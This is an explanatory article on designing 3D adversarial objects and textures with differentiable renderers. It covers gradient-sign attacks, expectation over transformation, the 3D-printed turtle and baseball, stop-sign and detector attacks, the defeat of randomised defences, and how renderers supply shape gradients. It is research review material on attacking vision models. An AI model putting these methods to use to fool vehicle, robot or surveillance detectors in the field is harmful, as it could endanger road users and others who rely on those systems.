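# Designing 3D Adversarial Objects and Textures with Differentiable Rendering

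## What is a 3D adversarial object, and why use a renderer to design one?

A 3D adversarial object is a physical or virtual object whose shape or surface pattern has been optimised to make a computer-vision model misinterpret images of it, usually from many viewpoints. Published examples include a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labels as a rifle, paint patterns that make vehicle detectors miss a car, and clothing that hides its wearer from person detectors. Researchers commonly design such objects with a differentiable renderer, a program that turns a 3D scene into an image and computes the derivative of each pixel with respect to the scene's parameters (its colours, shapes and lights). An optimisation program can use those derivatives to calculate how changing the object's surface would affect the model's error, then adjust the surface step by step until the model fails. These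 objects matter mainly because cars, robots and surveillance systems now act on what their cameras record, and anyone can alter what stands in front of a camera.

### Why an adversarial image is not enough

The idea began with flat digital images. An adversarial example, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define it, is an input that someone has deliberately designed to make a model err, although to a person it still resembles a valid input. One of the simplest recipes fits on a line. Take an image X with true label y, and let J(X, y) be the cost that training drives down, which is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. Then compute

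X_adv = X + ε · sign(∇J(X, y))

The gradient ∇J gives the rate at which the loss J grows as each colour value in the image increases, and "sign" keeps only whether that rate is positive or negative. The method then moves every value by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, an ε of 16 or less looks like faint noise or goes unnoticed.

Pixel attacks work only for someone who can edit the model's input directly. Someone who wants to affect a passing car can change things in the street but can't control the individual pixels the car's camera produces. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) point out in *MeshAdv* that an operator can stop pixel attacks by securing the camera.

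Adversarial images can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested this on Inception v3, an image classifier that assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and used software to crop out each picture. With a one-step attack at ε = 16, Inception labelled 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images correctly, against 79.8% of the photographed clean ones. An iterative attack, which takes many small steps towards the label with the lowest probability, produces subtler perturbations, and these survived less well. It cut accuracy to 1.0% on the digital files, but accuracy recovered to 60.0% on the photographs. Printing and photographing undid 72.2% of the iterative attacks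 and 12.5% of the one-step ones. The conditions were gentle, with normal indoor light, a phone pointed roughly straight at the page, and corner markers that let the software square up each photo.

A year later Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested printed attacks at different camera distances. They attacked YOLO, an object detector, which draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. They printed stop signs on office paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres the detector found 65% of the clean signs but only 29% of those with an iterative perturbation. At 1.5 metres it found 28% and 27%, so the perturbation had almost no effect. They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely erred, though in one run it labelled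 a perturbed sign as a sports ball for two frames.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Even clean signs mostly went undetected at 1.5 metres, which left little room for an attack to show an effect, and the researchers tested viewing angle in only one small trial. Contrary to the other results, a coarser pattern, which they had computed against a traffic-sign classifier, worked better from 1.5 metres than from 0.5. The results do support a narrower claim, that each pattern suited a limited range of distances. This is unsurprising, because the optimisation used a single fixed image and did not favour patterns that also worked from further away. The researchers asked in the paper whether anyone could build examples that are "adversarial for many or most viewing conditions". By December, three of the four had made physical objects that fool detectors, which they reported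 in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017).

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated Kurakin's experiment and found that printing destroyed perturbations calculated purely digitally. When the calculation instead used the model's predictions on photographs of the prints, the model's accuracy fell to zero in many cases. The test covered only six images, but the remedy carries over to solid objects, for which the calculation must include the whole path from surface to camera.

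### The scene as a set of numbers

A program can imitate a change of viewpoint on a flat print by rotating, stretching and rescaling the picture. *UNDREAM* (2025), a software framework for designing adversarial objects, starts from the limits of this approach, which works only for shapes and movements that a two-dimensional transformation can approximate. A car door curves away from the camera, and a turtle's belly comes into view only when someone turns the turtle over. Predicting what the camera will record in such cases requires a 3D model and a renderer.

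Most of this work represents the object as a mesh, a set of points in space (vertices) joined into triangles (faces). The colours are usually stored in a separate flat image, the texture, and a UV map records which point of the texture belongs to which point of the surface. Most surfaces cannot be flattened without distortion, so software cuts the mesh into patches, flattens each one and packs them into the texture image (Perla, Zhang and Mahdavi-Amiri, 2026, *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing*). Neighbouring patches meet on the object along seams. A surface's albedo is its own colour, apart from any lighting. Its BRDF is the function that gives how much of the light arriving from one direction leaves in another, which distinguishes matt paint from gloss.

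Xiao and colleagues write the formation of an image as

I = R(S; P, L)

where R is the renderer, S the object, P the camera and L the light. In their version S consists of vertices, faces and one colour per face. P holds the camera's distance, its two angles around the object and its tilt. L holds a few distant lamps and a uniform background light. The renderer multiplies each face's albedo by the light that reaches it, and that light depends on the angle. A face turned straight towards a lamp gets the lamp's full strength, a face at 60 degrees gets half, and a face turned away gets only the background light. The renderer then projects the faces onto the image and keeps the nearest one at each pixel. This simple version treats every surface as matt and leaves out shadows and light that bounces between surfaces, omissions that matter once someone makes the object and photographs it.

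### From the model's error back to the surface

Let g be the vision model and ℒ a loss that is low when g errs in the way the designer wants. For any scene parameter θ, such as the colour of one texture point, the chain rule gives

∂ℒ/∂θ = Σ (∂ℒ/∂Iₚ) · (∂Iₚ/∂θ), summed over all pixels p

Backpropagation through the model gives the first factor, just as in training, and the differentiable renderer gives the second. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) uses the chain rule to alter lights and shapes as well as colours. Shapes require an extra factor, because moving a vertex tilts a face, which changes the shading of the pixels.

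A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. A grey texture point has albedo t = 0.50 and appears in two pixels. Pixel A shows it face-on in bright light, and pixel B shows it at a slant in dim light. With the shape, camera and lights fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant, a form that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, write as Mx + b. Holding the rest of the texture still, suppose that

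I_A = 0.8t + 0.10 = 0.50
I_B = 0.3t + 0.20 = 0.35

Suppose also that backpropagation gives ∂ℒ/∂I_A = 2.0 and ∂ℒ/∂I_B = −1.0, so the loss would fall if A became darker and B brighter. The derivative of the loss with respect to the texture point's value t is 2.0 × 0.8 + (−1.0) × 0.3 = 1.3. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 lowers t to 0.50 − 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.37. Pixel A drops to 0.396 and pixel B to 0.311, and the loss falls by about 0.17.

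Pixel B changed in the wrong direction because it shares a patch of paint with pixel A, and the patch has only one colour. Someone editing the image directly would have darkened A and brightened B. In 3D, pixels no longer vary independently, so the designer has far fewer possible images to choose from. Xiao and colleagues count this constraint among the main difficulties of working in 3D.

Colours are easier to handle than shape. *Differentiable Rendering* (Kato, Beker and colleagues, 2020) shows that most steps of a renderer have ordinary derivatives. The exception is the choice of which triangle covers a pixel. That choice changes abruptly at an object's edges, so it needs special treatment when the shape changes.

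### Many views at once

Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, replaces the loss on one image with an average over many. In the notation above, the designer looks for the altered object S′ that minimises

E[ ℒ(g(R(S′; P, L))) + λ · d(R(S′; P, L), R(S; P, L)) ]

Here E is the average over cameras P and lights L drawn at random from a range that the designer chooses, d measures how different the altered object looks from the original S, and λ sets how much that difference counts. No program can render every view, so the optimiser draws a new random sample at each step and averages the gradients. If pixels A and B in the example came from two photographs, their contributions of 1.6 and −0.3 would average to 0.65. The point would still become darker, which helps in the first view and slightly harms the second. The full method also samples distortions such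 as camera noise. The pattern is optimised to work on average over the chosen range, which does not guarantee that it will work in views outside it.

### What counts as success

An attack is targeted if it aims for one chosen wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. For a classifier, a targeted loss falls as the probability of the chosen label rises, and an untargeted loss falls as the probability of the true label drops. Detectors need a different loss. Xiao and colleagues attacked YOLOv3, which divides the image into a grid. Each cell proposes several boxes, each with a position, a score for containing any object and a probability for every label. To make an object disappear, they lowered the highest probability that any box gave it. Lu and colleagues expected detectors to be harder to fool than classifiers because detectors place their boxes imprecisely, which would disrupt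 adversarial patterns, and they called their success surprising.

Applying the chain rule requires white-box access, which means having the model's internals, including its architecture and all its learned values. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. Such attackers commonly design the object against another model and hope that the effect transfers to the target. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) ranks transfer between models as the most critical remaining hurdle for practical attacks.

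The attack success rate is the share of test images on which the model errs as intended, and it means little without the exact rule for counting a success. In Kurakin's photographs, Inception misclassified 63.6% of the strongest one-step images, but it also misclassified 20.2% of the clean ones, so the perturbation did not cause every error. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding every view that either of their classifiers misclassified before the attack. Athalye and colleagues count a view as a success only if the classifier gives the chosen wrong label. This targeted rate can never exceed the untargeted rate on the same images, because the untargeted rate counts any wrong label.

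A test of a detector must also define when a predicted box is in the right place. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. If a predicted box of 10 by 10 pixels sits 2 pixels to the side of a true box of the same size, the overlap is 80, the total area is 120 and the IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 5 pixels, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. Average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 (AP@0.5) counts the first box as correct but not the second. To compute it, a program ranks all the detector's boxes by confidence and goes down the list, recording the share of boxes so far that are correct (precision) and the share of real objects found (recall). AP is the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and a lower score means a stronger attack, though missed objects, misplaced boxes and false alarms can all lower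 it.

### What a designer can change

A renderer can supply derivatives for nearly everything in a scene, including things that no one controls in the real world. The table lists each component, its real-world counterpart, and the number of works on it in the survey *RenderBender* (2025). That survey is the published version of *Adversarial Attacks Using Differentiable Rendering* (Hull, Kira and colleagues, 2024).

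| Component | What someone could change in the real world | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | Print, paint or wrap a surface | 15 |
| Material | Choose among existing finishes, such as matt or gloss | Within texture |
| Shape | Make a new object or add a part; reshaping a finished car is hard | 7 |
| Pose | Place or turn the object, but not fix the angle of a moving camera | 5 |
| Light | Set lamps indoors, but not the sun | 2 |
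| Sensor | Little, since the camera normally belongs to the system's owner | 1 |

The survey covers 28 works, of which 24 present attacks, three are surveys and one concerns metrics. The component counts add up to 30 because some works change more than one component. Texture is changed most often, which Hull and colleagues attribute to the field's origin in flat images. Another reason to prefer texture is that patterns are easy to print. Their list is an uneven sample that includes two general papers on adversarial attacks from 2016 but leaves out the 3D-printed turtle.

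## What did the 3D-printed turtle and baseball show?

The turtle work began as a rebuttal to Lu and colleagues, who had concluded from their printed stop signs in July 2017 that adversarial images posed little threat to self-driving cars. Andrew Ilyas, then an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recalls the reaction in MIT CSAIL's *Why did my classifier just mistake a turtle for a rifle?*: "We thought, there's no way that's true!" About a week after the claim, Athalye (2017) replied on OpenAI's website with *Robust adversarial inputs*. Athalye accepted that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. When one was enlarged by 0.2%, Inception v3 ranked "tabby cat" above the adversarial label, "desktop computer". But when Athalye optimised the picture over many random rescalings, it kept the wrong label across the whole range of scales, and a further version also kept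 it under random rotations, shifts and noise.

Anish Athalye, Logan Engstrom, Ilyas and Kevin Kwok then moved from pictures to solid objects. They 3D-printed a turtle that Inception v3 usually labels "rifle" and a baseball that it often labels "espresso". Wiyatno and colleagues describe these as perhaps the first adversarial textures on complex 3D shapes to work from different angles in the real world.

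### A renderer as a matrix

The team changed only the texture and left the shape alone, so for any fixed pose the picture is linear in the texture:

I = Mx + b

Here x lists the texture values, I lists the pixels, and b covers anything the paint does not affect, such as the background. Each row of the matrix M holds the weights for one pixel. The weights do not depend on x, so the derivative of the picture with respect to the texture is simply M, and the chain rule becomes

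∂ℒ/∂x = Mᵀ · ∂ℒ/∂I

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. The constant b is needed to produce the picture but drops out of the derivative. An ordinary renderer already works out which texture point appears at each pixel. The team modified one to return those coordinates, computed Mx + b from them, and differentiated that expression instead of the renderer. The price is that every new pose requires a new M and b.

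Suppose, with invented numbers, that the texture has two points with values x₁ = 0.40 and x₂ = 0.80, and the picture has three pixels. Pixel 1 shows the first point. Pixel 2 shows a blend of one quarter of the first and three quarters of the second. Pixel 3 shows the background. If light reaches the surface at 80% strength, then

I₁ = 0.8x₁ = 0.32
I₂ = 0.2x₁ + 0.6x₂ = 0.56
I₃ = 0.50

Suppose the goal is to increase the log-probability of "rifle", and backpropagation gives slopes of 1.0, −2.0 and 3.0 for the three pixels. The gradient for x₁ is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × (−2.0) = 0.4, and for x₂ it is 0.6 × (−2.0) = −1.2. The third pixel's slope is the steepest, but it has no effect because that pixel shows the background, which paint can't change. The second point should become darker, based on this pose alone.

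In the second pose, the first point is hidden and the second fills pixels 1 and 2 at half strength. If the slopes there are 2.0 and 1.0, the gradients are 0 for x₁ and 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.5 for x₂. Their averages over the two poses are 0.2 and 0.15, so the second point should become brighter after all. A step of size 0.1 gives x₁ = 0.42 and x₂ = 0.815. To a first approximation, this lowers the log-probability of "rifle" by 0.010 in the first pose and raises it by 0.0225 in the second.

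The linear form holds only while the paint at one point does not alter the light reaching another, so it fails when light bounces between coloured surfaces. For example, if two facing patches of albedo a each receive one unit of direct light plus a fifth of the light leaving the other, the light B leaving each patch satisfies B = a(1 + 0.2B), so B = a/(1 − 0.2a). At a = 0.4 this gives 0.43. Doubling the albedo to 0.8 gives 0.95, where a linear model would predict 0.87. This error is largest in hollows and folds, and it does not occur on an isolated convex object such as a baseball, which cannot light itself. Glossy highlights cause less error because a highlight whose brightness does not depend on the paint can be included in b. Overexposure also breaks the linear form, because a pixel that is already white cannot get brighter.

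### The objective and the sampled conditions

For a chosen wrong label y, the team looked for the texture x′ that maximises

E[ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

Here t renders a texture under randomly drawn conditions, P is the classifier's probability and x is the original texture. In the LAB colour space, the straight-line distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people, which is not true of red, green and blue values. The penalty compares the two renderings rather than the two textures, so a change that covers much of the picture adds more to the penalty than one hidden under the shell.

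The optimiser estimated the average from batches of 40 poses. Because computing M for a new pose is slow, each batch reused up to 32 poses from the previous step and added at least 8 new ones. The ranges below are for the printed objects, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1. The team's list for objects that were only rendered has just the first four rows.

| What varied | Range |
|---|---|
| Camera distance | 2.5 to 3.0 (no unit given) |
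| Horizontal and vertical shift | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Rotation | Any |
| Background | One solid colour, from 0.1 to 1.0 in each channel |
| Overall brightness | Multiply by 0.5 to 2.0; add −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Each colour channel separately | Multiply by 0.7 to 1.3; add −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Camera noise | Gaussian, standard deviation up to 0.1 |

The last three rows approximate the effects of lighting, cameras and the printer, whose colours varied from one print to the next. These approximations are crude but cover a wide range. If the multiplication comes first, the channel errors alone can turn a red value of 0.5 into anything from 0.20 to 0.80. They also fit the linear model, since multiplying and adding keep the picture linear in the texture until a value reaches black or white.

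### Results in simulation and in print

The simulated test used ten 3D models: a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi. For each model, the team chose 20 wrong labels at random and optimised a texture for each label, making 200 adversarial objects. They then rendered every object in 100 new random poses. For the physical test, they printed two objects, with randomly chosen target labels, and took 100 photographs of each.

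| Object | Chosen wrong label | Other wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten original models, rendered | 0.01% | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| 200 adversarial objects, rendered | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception v3 misclassified nearly a third of the renderings of unaltered objects but almost never gave them the target label, so its ordinary errors barely inflate the targeted success rate. It correctly classified the unaltered printed turtle and baseball in every photograph. For the turtle, the team counted any of the five turtle classes in ImageNet, the labelled image collection used to train Inception v3, as correct.

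The targeted success rate varied widely across the 200 3D objects, with a mean of 83.4%, a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points and a long tail of objects that worked poorly. Flat images were much easier. The rate averaged 96.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, over 1,000 images that the team shifted, rescaled and rotated by up to 22.5 degrees. The 3D objects also needed larger changes, with an average LAB distance per pixel about a hundred times that of the flat images.

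In photographs, the classifier failed to label the turtle a rifle 18 times in 100 and the baseball an espresso 41 times in 100. The team, labsix, made a stronger claim in its 2017 announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects*, writing that the classifier labels the turtle a rifle "at every viewpoint" and the baseball an espresso "at every angle". The team also showed that the objects still fooled the classifier against backgrounds that suit the true object and not the false label, such as water for the turtle and a baseball mitt for the ball.

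When the classifier missed the target label, it often chose a related one. After "rifle", the turtle's most frequent labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the baseball was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery". If the attacker only wants the classifier to report some kind of weapon, the turtle's success rate is higher than 82%. The pattern suggests that the optimised texture contains features the network uses for several related classes, though the team did not test this.

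### One classifier, two objects

All these results come from optimising against and testing on one classifier, Inception v3, to which the team had full access. The team 3D-printed only two objects, and the photographers chose the viewpoints by walking around each object and moving it up and down. Even if the photographs had been independent random samples, 100 of them would leave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on the turtle's figure and 10 on the baseball's. The actual uncertainty is larger because the photographers chose the views by hand.

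EOT can fail even under the conditions it samples. If the designer allows too little change to the texture, or samples conditions so varied that they destroy the pattern, an adversarial texture may not exist.

One outsider, Prabhant Singh, tested the turtle for the ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge by photographing it at a conference and running the pictures through six ImageNet classifiers. For the one photograph reported in detail, five of the six were wrong, and VGG16 gave "turtle" with a confidence of only 3.6%. None gave "rifle". A differently trained copy of Inception v3 gave "pencil sharpener", and others gave "table lamp", "bucket" and "mask". Singh took this as a sign that the turtle misleads models it was not designed for. The evidence is weak because Singh had no photographs of an unperturbed turtle for comparison. One network also labelled both the turtle and an unrelated adversarial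 cat "comic book" with 100% confidence, possibly because the code prepared the images incorrectly. There appears to be no published test of the turtle on a vision model from 2025 or 2026, so its effect on current systems is unknown.

### Did the turtle settle the dispute?

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) renewed their case in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, published the same month that labsix announced the turtle. Another group had made stop signs that fooled classifiers from several angles. Lu and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on that group's images and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. They argued that the signs had fooled the classifiers because the other group cropped each photograph closely around the sign, though a detector's own boxes rarely fit that closely, and then resized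 it before classification. This removed most of the effect of distance and slant.

Lu and colleagues also questioned why a network's errors would line up across a whole three-dimensional range of views, as they must for a pattern to keep working while two angles and the distance change. They thought it simpler to suppose that the cropping had removed the variation. The turtle counts against that explanation as a general rule, because its designers sampled from all possible rotations and the errors did line up. It is much weaker evidence about distance, because the nearest and farthest sampled positions differed by a factor of only 1.2, whereas Lu and colleagues took photographs from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, a factor of 3. In December they accordingly described the objects as working from different angles "at a roughly fixed distance".

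By then they had themselves attacked detectors, by averaging gradients over frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching a stop sign. All three of their patterns fooled Faster R-CNN when inserted digitally into new videos. When they printed the patterns, stuck them on a real sign and drove past, two worked only occasionally. The most extreme pattern was more effective, but anyone would notice it. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another attack on Faster R-CNN, also used stop-sign patterns that a person would probably notice but would still recognise as a stop sign.

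### Breaking randomised defences

EOT soon became a way to test defences as well. Some defences alter each image at random before classifying it, so that an attacker cannot know which version the network will receive. Mathematically this is the turtle's problem again, with the defender's random choices in place of the camera's position. For a classifier output f and a random alteration t,

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

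so an attacker who averages the gradients from enough random samples gets a usable direction.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) applied EOT to defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. One defence rescaled every image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and padded it at random to 331, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its designers had tested it against an attack that used a small, fixed set of combinations, which left the classifier 32.8% accurate, and they dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. EOT drew new combinations throughout the attack and cut the accuracy to zero while changing no colour value by more than about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten random trials. Against another defence, which randomly switches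 off parts of the network, the attack succeeded by averaging ten gradients at each step.

Seven of the nine defences they examined relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless to an attacker but did not remove the errors that a better gradient would find. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part, though EOT was responsible only for defeating the randomised ones. The paper also lists five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a one-step attack outperforming an iterative one. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. According to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, the list does not cover every case and cannot support that conclusion.

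### Patches, and the question of who would attack

The LAB penalty kept the turtle looking like a turtle. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used the same averaging but did not try to disguise the attack. They optimised a small printed image over random backgrounds, positions, sizes and rotations, so that it would work next to any object. VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, and when they placed the patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. A flat sticker needs no 3D renderer, and someone can design one without knowing the scene. The printable version works best within 20 degrees of upright, a narrower range than the turtle's.

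Justin Gilmer, who co-wrote that paper, soon questioned the wider field's assumptions. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need to make a change that people cannot notice, and found no compelling case. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. They criticized well over fifty papers that propose defenses against small perturbations, but did not discuss the turtle.

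Much of it still applies to the turtle. The colour penalty makes the task harder in order to keep the changes subtle, which no identified attacker needs, and a turtle that a classifier labels a rifle is more a curiosity than a danger. The reverse case is the alarming one, and MIT CSAIL's *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects* suggests that the method could produce a bomb that a classifier labels a tomato. The team did not print such an object, and putting a bomb in a bag would be a simpler way to hide it.

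Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, added a partial dissent, arguing that for security it matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. The turtle's error is repeatable, but finding it took full access to the classifier, and the only sign that other models share it is Singh's uncontrolled test.

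## How does a renderer produce gradients?

Athalye and colleagues avoided the hardest part of differentiating a renderer by keeping the turtle's shape fixed. Gradients for lighting are almost as easy to compute as gradients for texture, because doubling a lamp's strength doubles its contribution to every pixel. Gradients for shape are harder, because moving a vertex can also change which pixels a triangle fills.

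Rasterisation determines which triangle fills each pixel. An ordinary renderer selects the front triangle at the pixel's centre, and differentiable renderers differ mainly in how they handle the jumps this causes.

### An edge crossing a pixel

Take a row of pixels, each one unit wide, and look at the pixel that runs from 0 to 1. A triangle of brightness 0.9 covers everything to the left of position x, and a background of brightness 0.1 shows to the right. The renderer tests only the pixel's centre, at 0.5, so

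I(x) = 0.1 if x < 0.5, and 0.9 if x > 0.5

The slope is zero on both sides of the centre and undefined at the centre. As *GenDR* (2022) notes, conventional renderers are therefore formally differentiable almost everywhere. But these zero gradients aren't useful, because they don't indicate that the edge should move right when a brighter pixel would lower the vision model's loss.

A camera sensor collects light over the whole pixel. Averaging over the area gives

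I(x) = 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x, for x between 0 and 1

Now the slope is 0.8, the difference between the two colours. Moving the edge from x = 0.3 to x = 0.4 raises the pixel's brightness from 0.34 to 0.42.

Suppose that the same movement also tilts the triangle towards a lamp, so that its brightness rises by 0.2 per unit of x. The product rule then gives, at x = 0.3,

dI/dx = 0.3 × 0.2 + (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.06 + 0.80 = 0.86

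The interior term, 0.06, comes from the change in brightness inside the triangle. The boundary term, 0.80, comes from the edge moving across the background.

Testing more points in each pixel does not recover the boundary term. A program that averages a thousand random points will get the brightness right, at about 0.34. But when software differentiates that program, the 300 or so points inside the triangle each contribute a slope of 0.2 and the others contribute zero, so the average slope is 0.06. None of these slopes includes the change in brightness when the triangle's edge crosses a point. This also limits EOT, which relies on the gradient of an average equaling the average of the gradients. That equality holds for texture but fails for shape if the renderer tests single points.

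Another way to estimate the gradient is to nudge each vertex coordinate in turn and render again. A mesh of 10,000 vertices has 30,000 coordinates, so every optimisation step would need 30,000 extra renders. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass, if each step of the renderer has a usable derivative.

### Approximating the gradient

OpenDR, which Matthew Loper and Michael Black released in 2014, renders an image normally, then estimates the gradients from the finished pixels and a record of which triangle fills each one. *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (Laine, Hellsten and colleagues, 2020) compares this to measuring differences between neighbouring pixels and describes a resulting error. When a shiny tabletop slides sideways, the reflection of a lamp should stay in place because its position depends on the lamp and the camera,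 but OpenDR's gradient treats the reflection as moving with the table. OpenDR also has no derivatives for texture images, which rules it out for most adversarial work.

Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017), in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer*, also kept the ordinary picture but replaced the jump with a ramp when computing the gradient. For each pixel outside a triangle, their method finds how far the vertex would have to move before the triangle's edge reached the pixel's centre, and how much the colour would then change. The slope is the colour change divided by the distance:

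∂I/∂x ≈ δI / δx

In the example, the edge at 0.3 is 0.2 from the pixel's centre and the colour would change by 0.8, so the slope is 4, five times the true boundary term. The next two pixels, with centres at 1.5 and 2.5, get slopes of 0.67 and 0.36, although a small movement of the edge would not change them. The method also sets the slope to zero if darkening the pixel would reduce the loss, since moving the bright triangle closer could only brighten it. The result is not the derivative of any picture the renderer draws, an objection Laine and colleagues raise. But it can lead an optimiser to extend an outline towards distant pixels, which the true derivative would not.

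This renderer became a common choice for adversarial objects. Xiao and colleagues used it for *MeshAdv*, and according to *RenderBender* so did FCA, a 2022 attack that paints patterns on cars. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) used it in *Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?* to optimise logos on the clothes of 3D human models, and said that any other differentiable renderer would have worked. That is largely true for their purpose, because they changed only the logo's colours, so no edge moved and the approximation was never used. The same holds for other attacks that change only texture.

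### Blurring the picture

Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Rasterizer*, changed the picture itself so that it has an ordinary derivative. Each triangle j gets a degree of coverage at each pixel i,

D = sigmoid(± d² / σ)

where d is the distance from the pixel to the triangle's nearest edge, the sign is positive inside the triangle and negative outside, and σ sets the width of the blur. The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the default σ of 0.0001, a pixel exactly on the edge has a coverage of 0.5. At a distance of 0.01, coverage is 0.73 inside and 0.27 outside.

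A pixel can also jump when one triangle passes in front of another and the front colour switches. The Soft Rasterizer removes this jump by mixing the colours of all the triangles, with weights proportional to

D · exp(z / γ)

Here z runs from 0 at the far limit of the view to 1 at the near limit, and γ sets how strongly the nearest triangle dominates. Every triangle has some weight, so hidden triangles also receive gradients, which they do not in OpenDR or the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer. At the default setting of γ = 0.0001, however, these gradients are often negligible, because a triangle just 0.002 behind another has its weight cut by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Larger values of σ and γ strengthen the gradients but make solid surfaces blurry and partly transparent. In one demonstration, Liu, Li and colleagues fitted a cube's pose to a picture by starting with a strong blur and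 reducing it as the fit improved.

When the renderer blurs an adversarial object's edges, the vision model receives an image that no camera would produce. The gradient is correct for that image, but the attack could depend on the blurred edges.

The original Soft Rasterizer compares every pixel with every triangle, which becomes slow on large meshes. *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (Ravi, Reizenstein and colleagues, 2020) describes the PyTorch3D library, which keeps the same blending but mixes only the nearest K triangles at each pixel. Triangles further back get no gradient from that pixel. The paper's speed tests used K = 10 and K = 50. PyTorch3D also separates finding the triangles from colouring them, so a user can write a new lighting or material model in ordinary code and the library will differentiate it automatically.

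### Smoothing only the edges

In nvdiffrast, Laine and colleagues use the graphics card's fast rasteriser and then correct the edges. The renderer finds neighbouring pixels that show different triangles, locates the outline that passes between their centres, and blends one pixel's colour into the other according to where the outline crosses. The blend is zero when the outline crosses at the border between the two pixels and grows to one half when it crosses at a pixel's centre.

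In the example, the edge at 0.3 lies 0.3 past the pixel's left border, so the pixel takes 30% of the triangle's colour. Its brightness is 0.34 and the boundary slope is 0.8, both of which are exact. For a long diagonal edge, the coverage can be wrong by an eighth of a pixel. Errors are larger when the triangles on the outline are so small that they miss every pixel centre, because the software then never finds the outline there. Hidden triangles get no gradient. Laine and colleagues chose this because a triangle that doesn't affect the picture has a true derivative of zero.

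One test of the gradients was to scramble a cube's corner positions and colours, then try to recover them from images alone. This worked even at 4 × 4 pixels, where the average triangle covered about half a pixel. However, roughly a quarter of the runs at that resolution failed because the mesh folded through itself, and the reported averages exclude those runs. At 2 × 2 pixels the method failed.

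Laine and colleagues also tested texture filtering, which matters more for adversarial textures. A distant pixel covers a large patch of the texture, but a simple renderer reads only the few texture points under the pixel's centre, so only those points receive a gradient. Mipmapping, the usual remedy, stores the texture at several resolutions and reads the one that matches the size of the patch. When they optimised a texture to match pictures of a sphere at distances from 1.5 to 50, mipmapping improved the match from 25.6 to 32.9 decibels, which corresponds to cutting the mean squared error to about a fifth. Optimising a pattern to fool a detector from many distances poses the same problem, so a renderer without this filtering may give poor gradients even when the shape is fixed.

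### Simulating the light

The renderers above compute the light that travels from a lamp to a surface and on to the camera. Physically based renderers also follow light as it bounces between surfaces, which produces soft shadows, reflections and coloured light from nearby objects. At each point they solve the rendering equation, in which the light that leaves a surface is whatever it emits plus an integral, over all incoming directions ω, of the arriving light L times the reflectance f. In this notation f includes the effect of the angle at which the light arrives. The derivative of the integral with respect to a scene parameter θ splits as the one-pixel example did:

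∂/∂θ ∫ L f dω = ∫ ∂(L f)/∂θ dω + ∫ Δ(L f) · V dℓ

The second integral, the boundary term, runs along all the edges visible from the point. Δ(L f) is the jump in light across an edge, and V is the speed at which the edge moves sideways as θ changes. In the pixel example, the jump was 0.8 and the speed was 1. The boundary term appears at every bounce as well as at the camera. For example, if a chair moves in front of a lamp, its edge sweeps across the lamp as seen from each point on the wall, and the shadow shifts.

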